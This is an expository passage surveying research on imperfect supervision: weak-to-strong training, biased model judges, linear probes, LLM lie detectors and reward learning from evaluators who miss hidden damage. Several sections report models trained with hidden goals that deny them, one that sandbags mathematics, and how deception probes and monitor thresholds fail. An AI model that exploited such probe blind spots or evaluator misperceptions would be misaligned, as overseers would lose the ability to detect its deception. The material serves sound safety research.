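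Goel and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 tasks. Students gained more when they were less similar to their supervisors (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this relationship came from differences in accuracy. Controlling for them weakened the correlation to −0.35, which is still statistically significant.

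On average, training raised the students' accuracy from 75.1 percent to 82.5 percent, above their supervisors' 79.2 percent. Goel and colleagues also examined the questions that the supervisor answered correctly but a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. The students trained by the supervisor got 42.2 percent of these right, which suggests that they also acquired knowledge they had lacked. Some of these correct answers could be due to chance, because two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical mistakes.

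Similarity causes a different problem when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without access to the correct ones. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 51 percent to 41 percent. A judge that shares a model's misconception will accept the wrong answer, so the error never shows up in the feedback.

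Choosing a judge from another developer may not solve this, because among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. These results are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to make a model less similar to others without making it less capable.

### Selecting examples and labelling them

The opposing results are largely compatible because the teacher selects examples in the grid task but only labels them in weak-to-strong training. In the grid task, the student receives one example per class and generalizes from its position, so a badly placed example distorts the whole class, with no others to correct it. The teacher therefore needs information about how the student represents the items. In weak-to-strong training, someone else has already collected the examples. The teacher can label them without information about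 the student's features, and its errors may cancel out over thousands of labels.

Whether the teacher's errors cancel out depends on whether they are systematic in the student's own features. If the car teacher misjudges a certain design and the student also relies on design, the student can learn the mistake. On-policy distillation is also a form of labelling, but a teacher's reasoning habits recur across answers, which is probably why they overwrote JustRL's habits instead of averaging out.

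If this account is right, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when the student can predict the errors of only one. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix experiment. They trained weak supervisors on only the first k features that a GPT-4-family model computes for a set of science questions. The student used all the features, so it could reproduce any supervisor's labels exactly, including the wrong ones. It was hardly more accurate than its supervisor. They then created labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct ones at random, and the student became much more accurate than the labels it learned from.

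Dong and colleagues' formula gives the same answer for the first case. If all the teacher's directions are also the student's, c equals t, and the two noise errors are identical. In a third test, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student recovered to roughly the supervisor's accuracy before the flips, so it had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

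Different features alone do not always help, because the examples matter too. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider a teacher that classifies cows and camels partly by their background. Suppose 40 percent of its training images have an unusual background, such as a cow on sand, but only 10 percent of the images it labels for the student do. The teacher's errors grow as the mix of backgrounds differs more from its training mix, and the student picks up the teacher's average error on the images the student trains on.

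On a test set where half the images have unusual backgrounds, the background-related part of the teacher's error is proportional to (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. For a student that represents backgrounds completely differently, it is proportional to (0.1 − 0.4)² = 0.09. If typical and unusual images differ enough, this increase outweighs the benefit of averaging, and the student does worse than its teacher however many labels it gets.

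In tests on four image datasets, teachers trained on skewed data helped students less as the students' own images became more balanced. Liu and colleagues partly restored the gains by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss function that penalizes disagreement with the teacher's labels less. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons.

Human supervisors' errors may well be systematic. Burns and colleagues expect future models to have detailed representations of human behaviour, which would make a person's errors easy to predict and therefore to copy. In their main experiments, the largest students copied the fewest of the weak models' errors, so supervision by people may produce worse results than those experiments did.

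## Probes trained on human labels

A student model can learn its supervisor's systematic errors if it can predict them from its own features. Similarly, a probe can learn anything in the model's activations that predicts its human labels, so what it learns may not be the concept people had in mind.

### Fitting a linear probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether an image classifier represents horses. They run it on pictures with and without horses and record the activations z at one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

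score = w · z + b

Fitting adjusts w and b until pictures labelled "horse" score above zero and the others score below zero. The weights w define a direction in activation space. If the probe is accurate on new pictures, researchers often treat this direction as the model's own direction for "horse".

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, argues against this inference using two hypothetical probes for whether a restaurant review praises the service. The first responds only to service. The second also adds half a point if the review praises the food.

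| Review | First probe | Second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Good service, good food | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good service, bad food | 1 | 1 |
| Bad service, good food | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad service, bad food | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 0.75, both probes classify every review correctly. Both also have an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 1. AUROC, the usual measure for probes, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, counting ties as half, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. However, rewriting only the sentence about food changes the score that the second probe gives a review.

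Klein found the same thing in real probes. When opinions of food and service agreed in 90 percent of the training reviews, nine probes of Qwen2.5-7B were statistically as accurate as the best one. Reversing only the opinion of the food moved their scores for service by 54 to 83 percent of the average gap between good and bad service. When the two attributes were uncorrelated in the training data, this systematic shift was smaller but still present in some of the restaurant probes. It mostly disappeared in three other tests, including one that distinguished surgeons' biographies from nurses', with gender as the second attribute.

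A probe can learn to rely on a correlation that exists only in its training set. Klein selected product reviews for training in which first-person writing correlated with negative sentiment, and the probes came to rely on first-person writing even though it is otherwise unrelated to whether a review is negative.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes for 148 kinds of object on pictures that didn't contain the object. They used ResNet50, a convolutional image classifier. For each object, they first fitted an ordinary probe to 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. They ran this probe on more pictures without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives, now labelled as containing the object, from ordinary pictures without it.

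On new pictures, the ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy and the false-positive probes 74 percent, where guessing would give 50. The cosine between the two probes' directions averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room.

The similarity is partly due to the procedure, because the second probe learned from pictures that the ordinary probe selected. A false positive for "horse" could show a cow in a pasture, which would teach the second probe about legs and coats as well as pasture. But the 74 percent result shows that a probe can be fairly accurate without training on any examples of its concept.

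Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose measures that reveal more than accuracy does. For *hard accuracy*, they replace the background of each test picture with a random one that doesn't contain the object. A probe that detects horses by the pasture around them should then fail. A linear probe's score is a sum of contributions from each location in the picture. The *segmentation score* is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline, so it also depends on how much of the picture the object fills.

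The table compares ordinary probes with probes trained to match the outline people drew around each object. "Shared weights" means the probe uses the same weights everywhere in the picture. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Ordinary, shared weights | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
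| Trained on outlines, shared weights | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |

The ordinary probes did little better than guessing when the pictures had new backgrounds. Some of that drop may come from the network itself, which was not trained on such composite pictures. Maps of the probes' scores also suggest that the probes relied on the background. Many probes for "building" relied on the upper corners of the picture, possibly to detect sky.

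Outlines are more detailed than the labels "horse" and "no horse" because they show where the horse is. A probe that detects pasture therefore no longer fits the outlines as well as one that detects the horse. But outlines also favour features that cover the whole object. The "car" probe trained on outlines responded to shiny metal, while the ordinary probe responded to wheels and road.

A third measure, *augmentation robustness*, compares the change in a probe's score with the change in the activations when the researchers mirror a picture, remove its colour, add noise or swap its background. Every probe scored above 0.9 out of 1. A random direction in a space of so many activations would also score close to 1, so these scores are weak evidence that the probes are robust.

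### Two labels that never disagree

In these examples, the concept and its companion did not always occur together in the training data, so a better fit could in principle have separated them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies *perfect aliasing*, the extreme case in which two labels agree on every training example.

The experiment is a game in which the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change at random from trial to trial, so the letter alone doesn't reveal the answer.

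A developer who wants a lie detector may have labelled examples only from situations where the model is honest. In the game, that means fitting a probe for the secret bit on ally trials alone. On those trials, the true bit always equals the answer the model is supposed to give. A probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer would have the same inputs and labels, so they would be the same probe.

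On rival trials, the two readings make opposite predictions. Let s₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the bit is 0. Leaving ties aside,

AUROC for the truth = P(s₁ > s₀).

A rival trial with a prescribed answer of 1 is one where the bit is 0, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − P(s₁ > s₀).

The two AUROCs therefore always sum to one, with ties counting half towards each. Suppose two trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with bit 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four possible pairs (0.4 against 0.3), so the AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. A probe that scores low for the truth thus scores high for the prescribed answer, and its low score doesn't show whether the model has lost the truth.

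Jayabahu compared probes fitted on only ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials. The table shows their AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, measured at each model's last layer. Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, and others were only told to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Fitted on allies | Fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
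| Gemma-2-9B, trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, constant answer | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained, constant answer | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The other probe's perfect score shows that Gemma still represented the true bit, although an AUROC of 0.006 could look like evidence that it had stopped representing the truth or learned to hide it. The labels alone don't determine which reading a probe learns, since the last two models learned to give every rival the same answer, which is false about half the time, and their ally-fitted probes mostly followed the truth. The reading can also depend on the layer. In the first Gemma run, the ally-fitted probe followed the truth in earlier layers and reversed only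 in the later ones, closer to the model's answer.

The probe may have got its perfect scores by reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt stated it. The probe fitted on both contexts also had about twice as many training examples, 700 against 350, including labelled rival trials that a developer may not have. Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal amounts of data, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from separating the labels.

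A further experiment partly addresses the first limit by making the model work out the bit, comparing the lengths of two queues under a rule in the prompt. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both contexts did no better than chance up to layer 16 but reached 1.000 in deeper layers. When the bit was stated instead, it was readable by layer 4. The probe was therefore probably not reading a copied token. However, no model in this version of the game reliably deceived rivals.

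The results also don't show that the model uses the direction the probe found. Adding that direction to the trained Gemma model's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

### Comparing probes across prompts

The same ambiguity can make a model seem to change when only the probe has changed. Jayabahu tested 15 different instructions telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals, in a version of the game where the model answered with the bit itself. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction and used it unchanged to score the other 14, then, for comparison, fitted a new probe on the ally trials under each instruction.

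The refitted probes' AUROCs for the truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one instruction, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally trials, so the developer could not have detected the refitted probe's failure by testing on ally trials.

Freezing a probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu fitted a probe on both contexts with the bit stated, then applied it to a trained Gemma model that had to infer the bit. The frozen probe's score fell to 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. It helps to report both scores, because a frozen probe can fail if the activations have changed, and a refitted probe can fail if the new fit has found a different direction.

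### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception, plus a version of one adapted to chat. They had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. An answer counted as a lie if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant, even if it fitted the character.

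In the first test, the false answers followed a prompt that assigned the character, and the true answers followed a prompt for a helpful assistant. A probe could pass by distinguishing the prompts, so in the second test both kinds of answer followed the character prompt.

Three more tests set truth against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.
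- **Persona belief.** The prompt says that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. Its first column describes the distinction labeled in each probe's training data. The last row is for von Klinski and colleagues' own probe.

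| What the labels separated | Different prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
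| Characters who are honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Honest and deceptive answers, read after "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
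| True and false answers, some against instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two probes trained on honesty instructions are the clearest case of a label that marks something other than what it is meant to. Their training data contained only true statements, each paired with both instructions, so the label recorded which instruction the model had received. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6 percent of the variance in such probes' performance.

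On the compliance test, every earlier probe but one scored below chance, and the exception scored below chance on several other tests. Truth and compliance are exact opposites in this test, so by Jayabahu's calculation a score of 0.032 for truth is a score of 0.968 for compliance. Even the probes trained on true and false statements failed, presumably because their training data included no cases where the true answer conflicted with an instruction. The probes may not be tracking compliance itself, since tracking anything else that always accompanied the compliant answers would produce the same scores.

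von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on true and false statements and added questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. The labels still followed the facts, so in these examples the true answer was both disobedient and unlikely. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. Its 0.976 on characters is better evidence, because its training data contained none.

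Whether the older probes are wrong when a model plays a character depends on the definition of "lie". A model playing a flat-earther is arguably reporting the character's beliefs honestly. Von Klinski and colleagues chose the assistant's beliefs as the standard because users read the same falsehood either way. A probe that follows the character's beliefs has learned a different concept that also fits the word "lie".

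### The case from held-out results

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who developed three of the eight probes, had reported much better results in 2025. Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for their probes trained on contrasting instructions and tested on separate cases of strategic deception. If a probe works this well on new kinds of data, the exact meaning of its training labels may seem unimportant.

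However, new data can rule out the possibility that a probe detects something other than deception only if they separate the two. If the lies all come from scenarios about deception and the honest answers don't, a probe that detects the topic will pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledged that their probe partly detected the topic. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of the probes on honest uses of false or deceptive sentences, including open sarcasm, an actor's rehearsal and a translation. The probes often flagged these as deception.

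A probe with a high AUROC can also miss many lies in practice, because a monitor needs a threshold that rarely flags honest answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in how the released code set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deception caught from at least 96 percent to 73.2 percent, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9 percent of cases at the same false-positive rate.

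More varied training data may answer some of these objections. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half the transcripts contained a falsehood, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the transcript. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that the text doesn't reveal. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995, which wording can't explain.

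The probe also scored each denial by comparing its output after a "yes" and a "no" to a follow-up question about honesty. The comparison should cancel much of any general reaction to the topic. But the model's own probabilities for the two answers worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 across eight models with hidden goals, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

Cooney and colleagues had obtained much worse results with models of this kind, including seven of those eight. Their best probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Part of the difference must come from the measure, because balanced accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold. The good results from the models' own probabilities also suggest that varied training data aren't the whole explanation.

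One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' models promoted a fictional cloud provider to business customers and denied doing so, but behaved normally towards free users. The probe flagged 94 percent of its false denials to business customers, but only 2 percent of the same denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to a free user. As with the flat-earther, the probe's score depends on whose belief the label refers to.

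### Three explanations for a failed probe

A probe can fail because the model lacks the concept, because the model encodes it in another form, or because the labels also fit something else. Accuracy on new data of the same kind as the training data gives a first clue to the cause. As Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out, a probe usually does badly on such data if the concept is missing or encoded differently. If the labels were ambiguous, the probe can do well on that data and still fail on other kinds.

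A model can represent a concept in a different form from the one used in human labels. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a language model learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. Linear probes did badly at finding whether each square held a black or a white disc, but non-linear probes did well. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, and that linear probes work when trained on those labels.

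The rules explain why, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that a legal move depends only on which discs are one's own. To convert to the human labels, write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. Then

colour = owner × player to move,

with +1 for black. A linear probe can add these two quantities but can't multiply them. The 2023 study also changed the model's moves by editing the "mine" and "theirs" directions, so the model uses them.

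Trying other labels or a non-linear probe therefore helps to show whether the model lacks a concept or represents it in another form. But a non-linear probe may do some of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence than a successful edit. Its failure at one layer isn't conclusive either, because the inferred bit in Jayabahu's game became readable only deeper in the network.

Before concluding that a model lacks a concept, researchers also need to check whether its input contained the necessary information. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is how well simple parts of the input predict the target, and a ceiling, which is how well the whole input does:

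share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one test, a small transformer had to infer how much the true effects varied among a set of studies. On a new kind of data, the probe's R² (the share of variation it predicts) fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The new data contained less information about this quantity, so the ceiling (the highest R² possible) also fell, from 0.76 to 0.40. With a floor of zero, the probe reached 84% of the ceiling before and 85% after. The model recovered about the same share of the available information as before, so the fall in R² does not show that it stopped representing the quantity.

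Beliefs are harder to check, because there is no independent ceiling. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a model that deliberately did badly at mathematics and denied it. Their probe scored 0.63 on its denials, but 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. They take this as evidence that, without the example, the model didn't believe it had the goal of doing badly. As Cooney and colleagues point out, showing what a model believes is already a form of lie detection, so the argument is partly circular.

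To test for ambiguous labels, researchers need cases where the candidate concepts imply different labels, such as horses on beaches, rival trials or correct answers in the wrong brackets. A score far below chance on these cases suggests that relevant information is present but the probe's output is reversed. Adding labelled cases like these to the training data can then separate the concepts. The same ambiguity arises when a model is trained to report the information it holds, since it can instead learn to imitate what a person would say.

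Even when there are too few such cases to train on, they can help in choosing a probe. Klein picked the restaurant probes that did best on reviews where food and service disagreed. For Qwen, this reduced food's influence from 69 to 54 percent of the gap between good and bad service and lowered AUROC by only 0.012. When the candidates included probes that first removed the food direction from the activations, food's influence fell to 34 percent.

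All these tests require someone to name the competing concept first, which is impossible when people have no label for it and can be hard even when the concept is familiar. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed von Klinski and colleagues' tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance almost perfectly. But it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so it was probably tracking something that none of the three tests covered.

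## Human feedback on behaviour the evaluator misreads

People judging a model's behaviour can misread what it did and give wrong feedback, whereas a probe can learn the wrong concept even when all its labels are correct. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that training a simulated robot hand on people's choices between pairs of short clips taught it to stop between the camera and a ball, where it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

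OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. This kind of fix requires someone to notice what the evaluators get wrong and find a way to show it to them. Lang and Forré explore leaving the evaluator's view as it is and changing how the training program interprets the feedback. If the program accounts for the evaluator's belief that the hand was grasping the ball, it can credit grasping rather than hovering.

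### Ratings of believed features

In their theory, the worth of a course of behaviour, or *trajectory*, is the sum of its features' strengths in the evaluator's ontology, each multiplied by the value the evaluator places on that feature. The evaluator's rating uses the strengths that the evaluator believes the features have:

true worth = Σ value × true strength

rating = Σ value × believed strength.

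The values are the same in both formulas, so any error in the rating comes from the evaluator's beliefs. The two strengths can differ because the evaluator didn't see something, or saw it and didn't understand it.

Suppose an agent does a job on someone's computer. The evaluator values "task done" at 1 and "hidden damage" at −5 (both numbers are invented), but never perceives the damage.

| Trajectory | Task done | Hidden damage | True worth | Damage perceived | Rating |
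|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Training on these ratings favours A, although B is better by 4.8. Training on the evaluator's comparisons of the two also favours A. Under the usual model of human choices, with β = 1, this evaluator picks A 55 percent of the time, while one who perceived the damage would pick it less than 1 percent of the time. More comparisons would only measure the 55 percent more precisely. Because the evaluator believes the damage has a strength of zero, its value is multiplied by zero in every rating. The ratings would be identical if damage were worth 0 or +100, so no amount of such feedback can reveal that it is worth −5.

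### When feedback determines the values

A program given the believed strengths can treat each rating as an equation with the values as unknowns. In the example, both equations give a value of 1 for finishing the task, and neither contains the value of damage.

Lang and Forré call what the feedback leaves open the *ambiguity*. To find it, one takes every change to the values that leaves all the ratings the same and calculates how much each changes the true worth of the trajectories. Here, the value of damage can change by any amount x, which changes the worth of A by x and doesn't affect B. The feedback therefore fixes the worth of B at 0.8 but leaves the worth of A completely open. A cautious program could use this information to choose B.

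Suppose the evaluator also gives a rating of −4 to a trajectory C, which has the same true features as A, but its damage is easy to see. Subtracting 1 for the finished task leaves −5 for the damage, so the program can calculate that A is worth −4, even though the evaluator still gives it a 1. Lang and Forré work through a similar case in which a reviewer misses a security flaw in one piece of code but recognises one in another.

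The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the evaluator has at some point believed were present. In the example, B and C are enough, because any pair of strengths is a weighted sum of (0.8, 0) and (1, 1). So the evaluator can misread many trajectories but must recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time. Partial recognition is also enough. If the evaluator perceived the damage in C at half its strength, the rating would be 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, and a program that accounted for the halving would still arrive at −5.

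Prior knowledge about the values can take the place of missing feedback. Lang and Forré imagine a hand and a button in a two-by-two grid, watched from below by an evaluator who can't tell how high either one is. Only pressing the button can earn a reward. If the program allows every possible reward for pressing, the feedback leaves some ambiguity. For instance, a reward of +1 for pressing in one scene and −1 in its upside-down mirror image would cancel out in every rating, because the evaluator can't tell the two scenes apart. If the program allows only rewards that are the same for mirrored and rotated scenes, the feedback determines the reward completely.

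All of this requires the true strengths as well as the believed ones. To correct the rating of A, the program has to detect damage that the evaluator missed, so it must be better than the evaluator at recognising the features the evaluator cares about.

### Using a model's features instead

Nobody has a complete list of an evaluator's features, let alone a table of what the evaluator believes about each trajectory. Lang and Forré therefore look for a substitute set of features that *covers* the evaluator's. This means that whatever values the evaluator has, some set of values for the substitute features gives the same true worths and the same ratings. This holds if each of the evaluator's features is a weighted sum of the substitute features, with the same weights for true and believed strengths. The program doesn't need to find these weights.

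For example, the substitute features might be "task done", "files deleted" and "passwords exposed", and the evaluator's "damage" might be the sum of the last two. Values of 1, −5 and −5 then reproduce the evaluator's judgements. But using the substitute features can increase the ambiguity. If the damage in C consisted of deleted files, its rating would establish that deleting files is worth −5 but leave the value of exposing passwords unknown. With the evaluator's own features, the same rating would have determined both values. Lang and Forré prove that a covering set always leaves at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's own features. If it leaves none, it yields the correct worth of every trajectory.

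They suggest taking the substitute features from the internal activations of a *foundation model*, a large model trained on broad data. The procedure has three steps.

1. Run the model on what the evaluator saw and record its activations.
2. Fit a linear probe that predicts the evaluator's ratings from these activations.
3. Run the model on the full trajectory, apply the same probe, and use the result as the reward.

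The hidden-damage example shows why the first step uses only what the evaluator saw. In the table, the full record includes the damage in A. The last two rows assume that A and C have the same number of ratings.

| What the model reads when fitting the probe | Trajectories rated | Learned value of damage | Calculated worth of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full record | A and B | 0 | 1 |
| What the evaluator saw | A and B | Undetermined | Undetermined |
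| The full record | A, B and C | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| What the evaluator saw | A, B and C | −5 | −4 |

In the first row, a trajectory with damage has a good rating, so the probe learns that damage is harmless. An ordinary reward model can make this mistake if it has more information than the evaluator. In the third row, the probe cannot distinguish A from C, which have ratings of 1 and −4, so its best fit is halfway between the two ratings.

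Restricting what the model reads doesn't help if the evaluator saw the damage but failed to understand it, because the model may understand it. The model's activations would have to match the evaluator's understanding instead. To achieve this, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier version of the model from partway through training. They acknowledge that a prompted model may give human-like answers while its activations still encode what a person would miss. Something similar happened in Jayabahu's game, where a model's activations still held the secret bit it was lying about. If the prompted model's activations did encode what a person would miss, the probe would make the same mistake as in the first row. The earlier version would have to encode features in the same way as the finished model, or a probe fitted to one would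 not work on the other.

Lang and Forré present the proposal as preliminary and haven't tested it. It depends on a linear translation from activations to human concepts, and whether one exists is a separate empirical question. It also needs a model that can compute every feature the evaluator cares about, including features that no person can judge, such as whether an unproved conjecture is true. Other researchers take the more direct approach of training a model to answer questions about what happened, so that the evaluator could ask about damage.

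### Robots that lack the person's feature

The learner can also be the one that lacks a feature, in which case it misinterprets feedback that is perfectly accurate. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup and learns when people push it. The robot minimises a cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's distance from the table. After a push, it updates each weight:

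new weight = old weight − α × (feature after the push − feature before)

where α sets the size of the update. Suppose a person turns the cup upright, but the robot has no feature for the cup's angle. The push also happens to lower the arm, which reduces the distance feature from 10 to 9. With α = 0.1, the weight on distance rises by 0.1, and from then on the robot carries the cup closer to the table, which nobody asked for. In the experiments, corrections of this kind made the robot's path oscillate.

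The researchers' remedy is to estimate how well the robot's features explain each push. A person who wants the cup lower will probably push straight down. The robot therefore calculates the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, and its confidence is inversely proportional to the wasted effort:

confidence ∝ 1 / (size of the push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²)

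If the squared sizes are 10 and 9.5, the person wasted little effort and the push was probably about distance. If they are 10 and 1, the confidence is 18 times lower, so the robot mostly ignores the push.

Twelve people tested this on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up behaving significantly closer to what was intended than with the ordinary update, but when it had the feature, there was no significant difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning, but they didn't rate the robot's understanding of the task significantly higher. This is expected, because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned to hold the cup upright.

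The method fails when a known feature happens to fit the feedback. In another test, 12 people showed the robot how to keep the cup away from their bodies, which none of its features represented. Some of their paths also stayed away from a laptop, and the robot had a feature for that. From one such path, it inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. This is aliasing again, and Bobu and colleagues expect it to get worse as robots' sets of possible goals grow, since one goal will nearly always fit a single demonstration. More varied demonstrations help, because a wrong goal is less likely to fit them all.

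### Teaching the missing feature

The later *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) has the robot ask for *feature traces* when low confidence indicates that it can't explain a correction. To teach it about the laptop, for example, a person places the arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away, repeating this in other directions. The feature should weaken along each trace, so each position should score higher than all later ones. A trace with 39 positions, the average in the main experiment, therefore provides 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. A small neural network learns the feature from these comparisons, and the robot then reinterprets the original correction with the new feature included.

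The usual alternative is to learn the whole reward from demonstrations of the task, although many rewards can explain the same demonstration. A person who steers a cup around a laptop may want to keep the cup away from the laptop, or may just like curved paths. In three tasks, the method with feature traces came closer to the true reward than learning from demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. It also did better when the traces came from 12 people using a simulator and the demonstrations came from an expert with the physical robot.

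These participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. It is less clear whether people can teach a feature they noticed themselves while correcting a robot, or an abstract one such as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The extended method usually beat learning from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in a simulator.

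The method works because the person has the concept and can demonstrate it. If the damage is hidden, the person would instead have to learn about it from something that had detected it.

### Are values linear in features?

Lang and Forré's formulas add up the contributions of separate features, but how much people value an outcome often depends on combinations of features. A person might assign a penalty of 1 to losing a file that has a backup, 1 to losing only the backup, and 100 to losing both. Adding the first two penalties would give 2 for losing both.

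Adding a third feature, "both lost", worth −98, restores the sum. A sufficiently rich set of features can represent any values this way. Lang and Forré point out that a single feature called "goodness" would do, but it would be useless because measuring it would require already knowing the worth of every trajectory. Assuming linearity therefore means assuming that a manageable number of features is enough. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,023 possible combinations of one or more, and if each combination can have its own value, the evaluator has to recognise enough different combinations to determine them all. In the example, someone who has noticed lost files and lost backups, but never both together, has given no feedback about the −98.

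The formulas also assume that the evaluator weighs possible damage in proportion to its probability. If the believed strength of damage is 0.5 because the evaluator thinks there is an even chance of it, the rating falls half as much as it would for certain damage. A cautious evaluator might lower it by much more.

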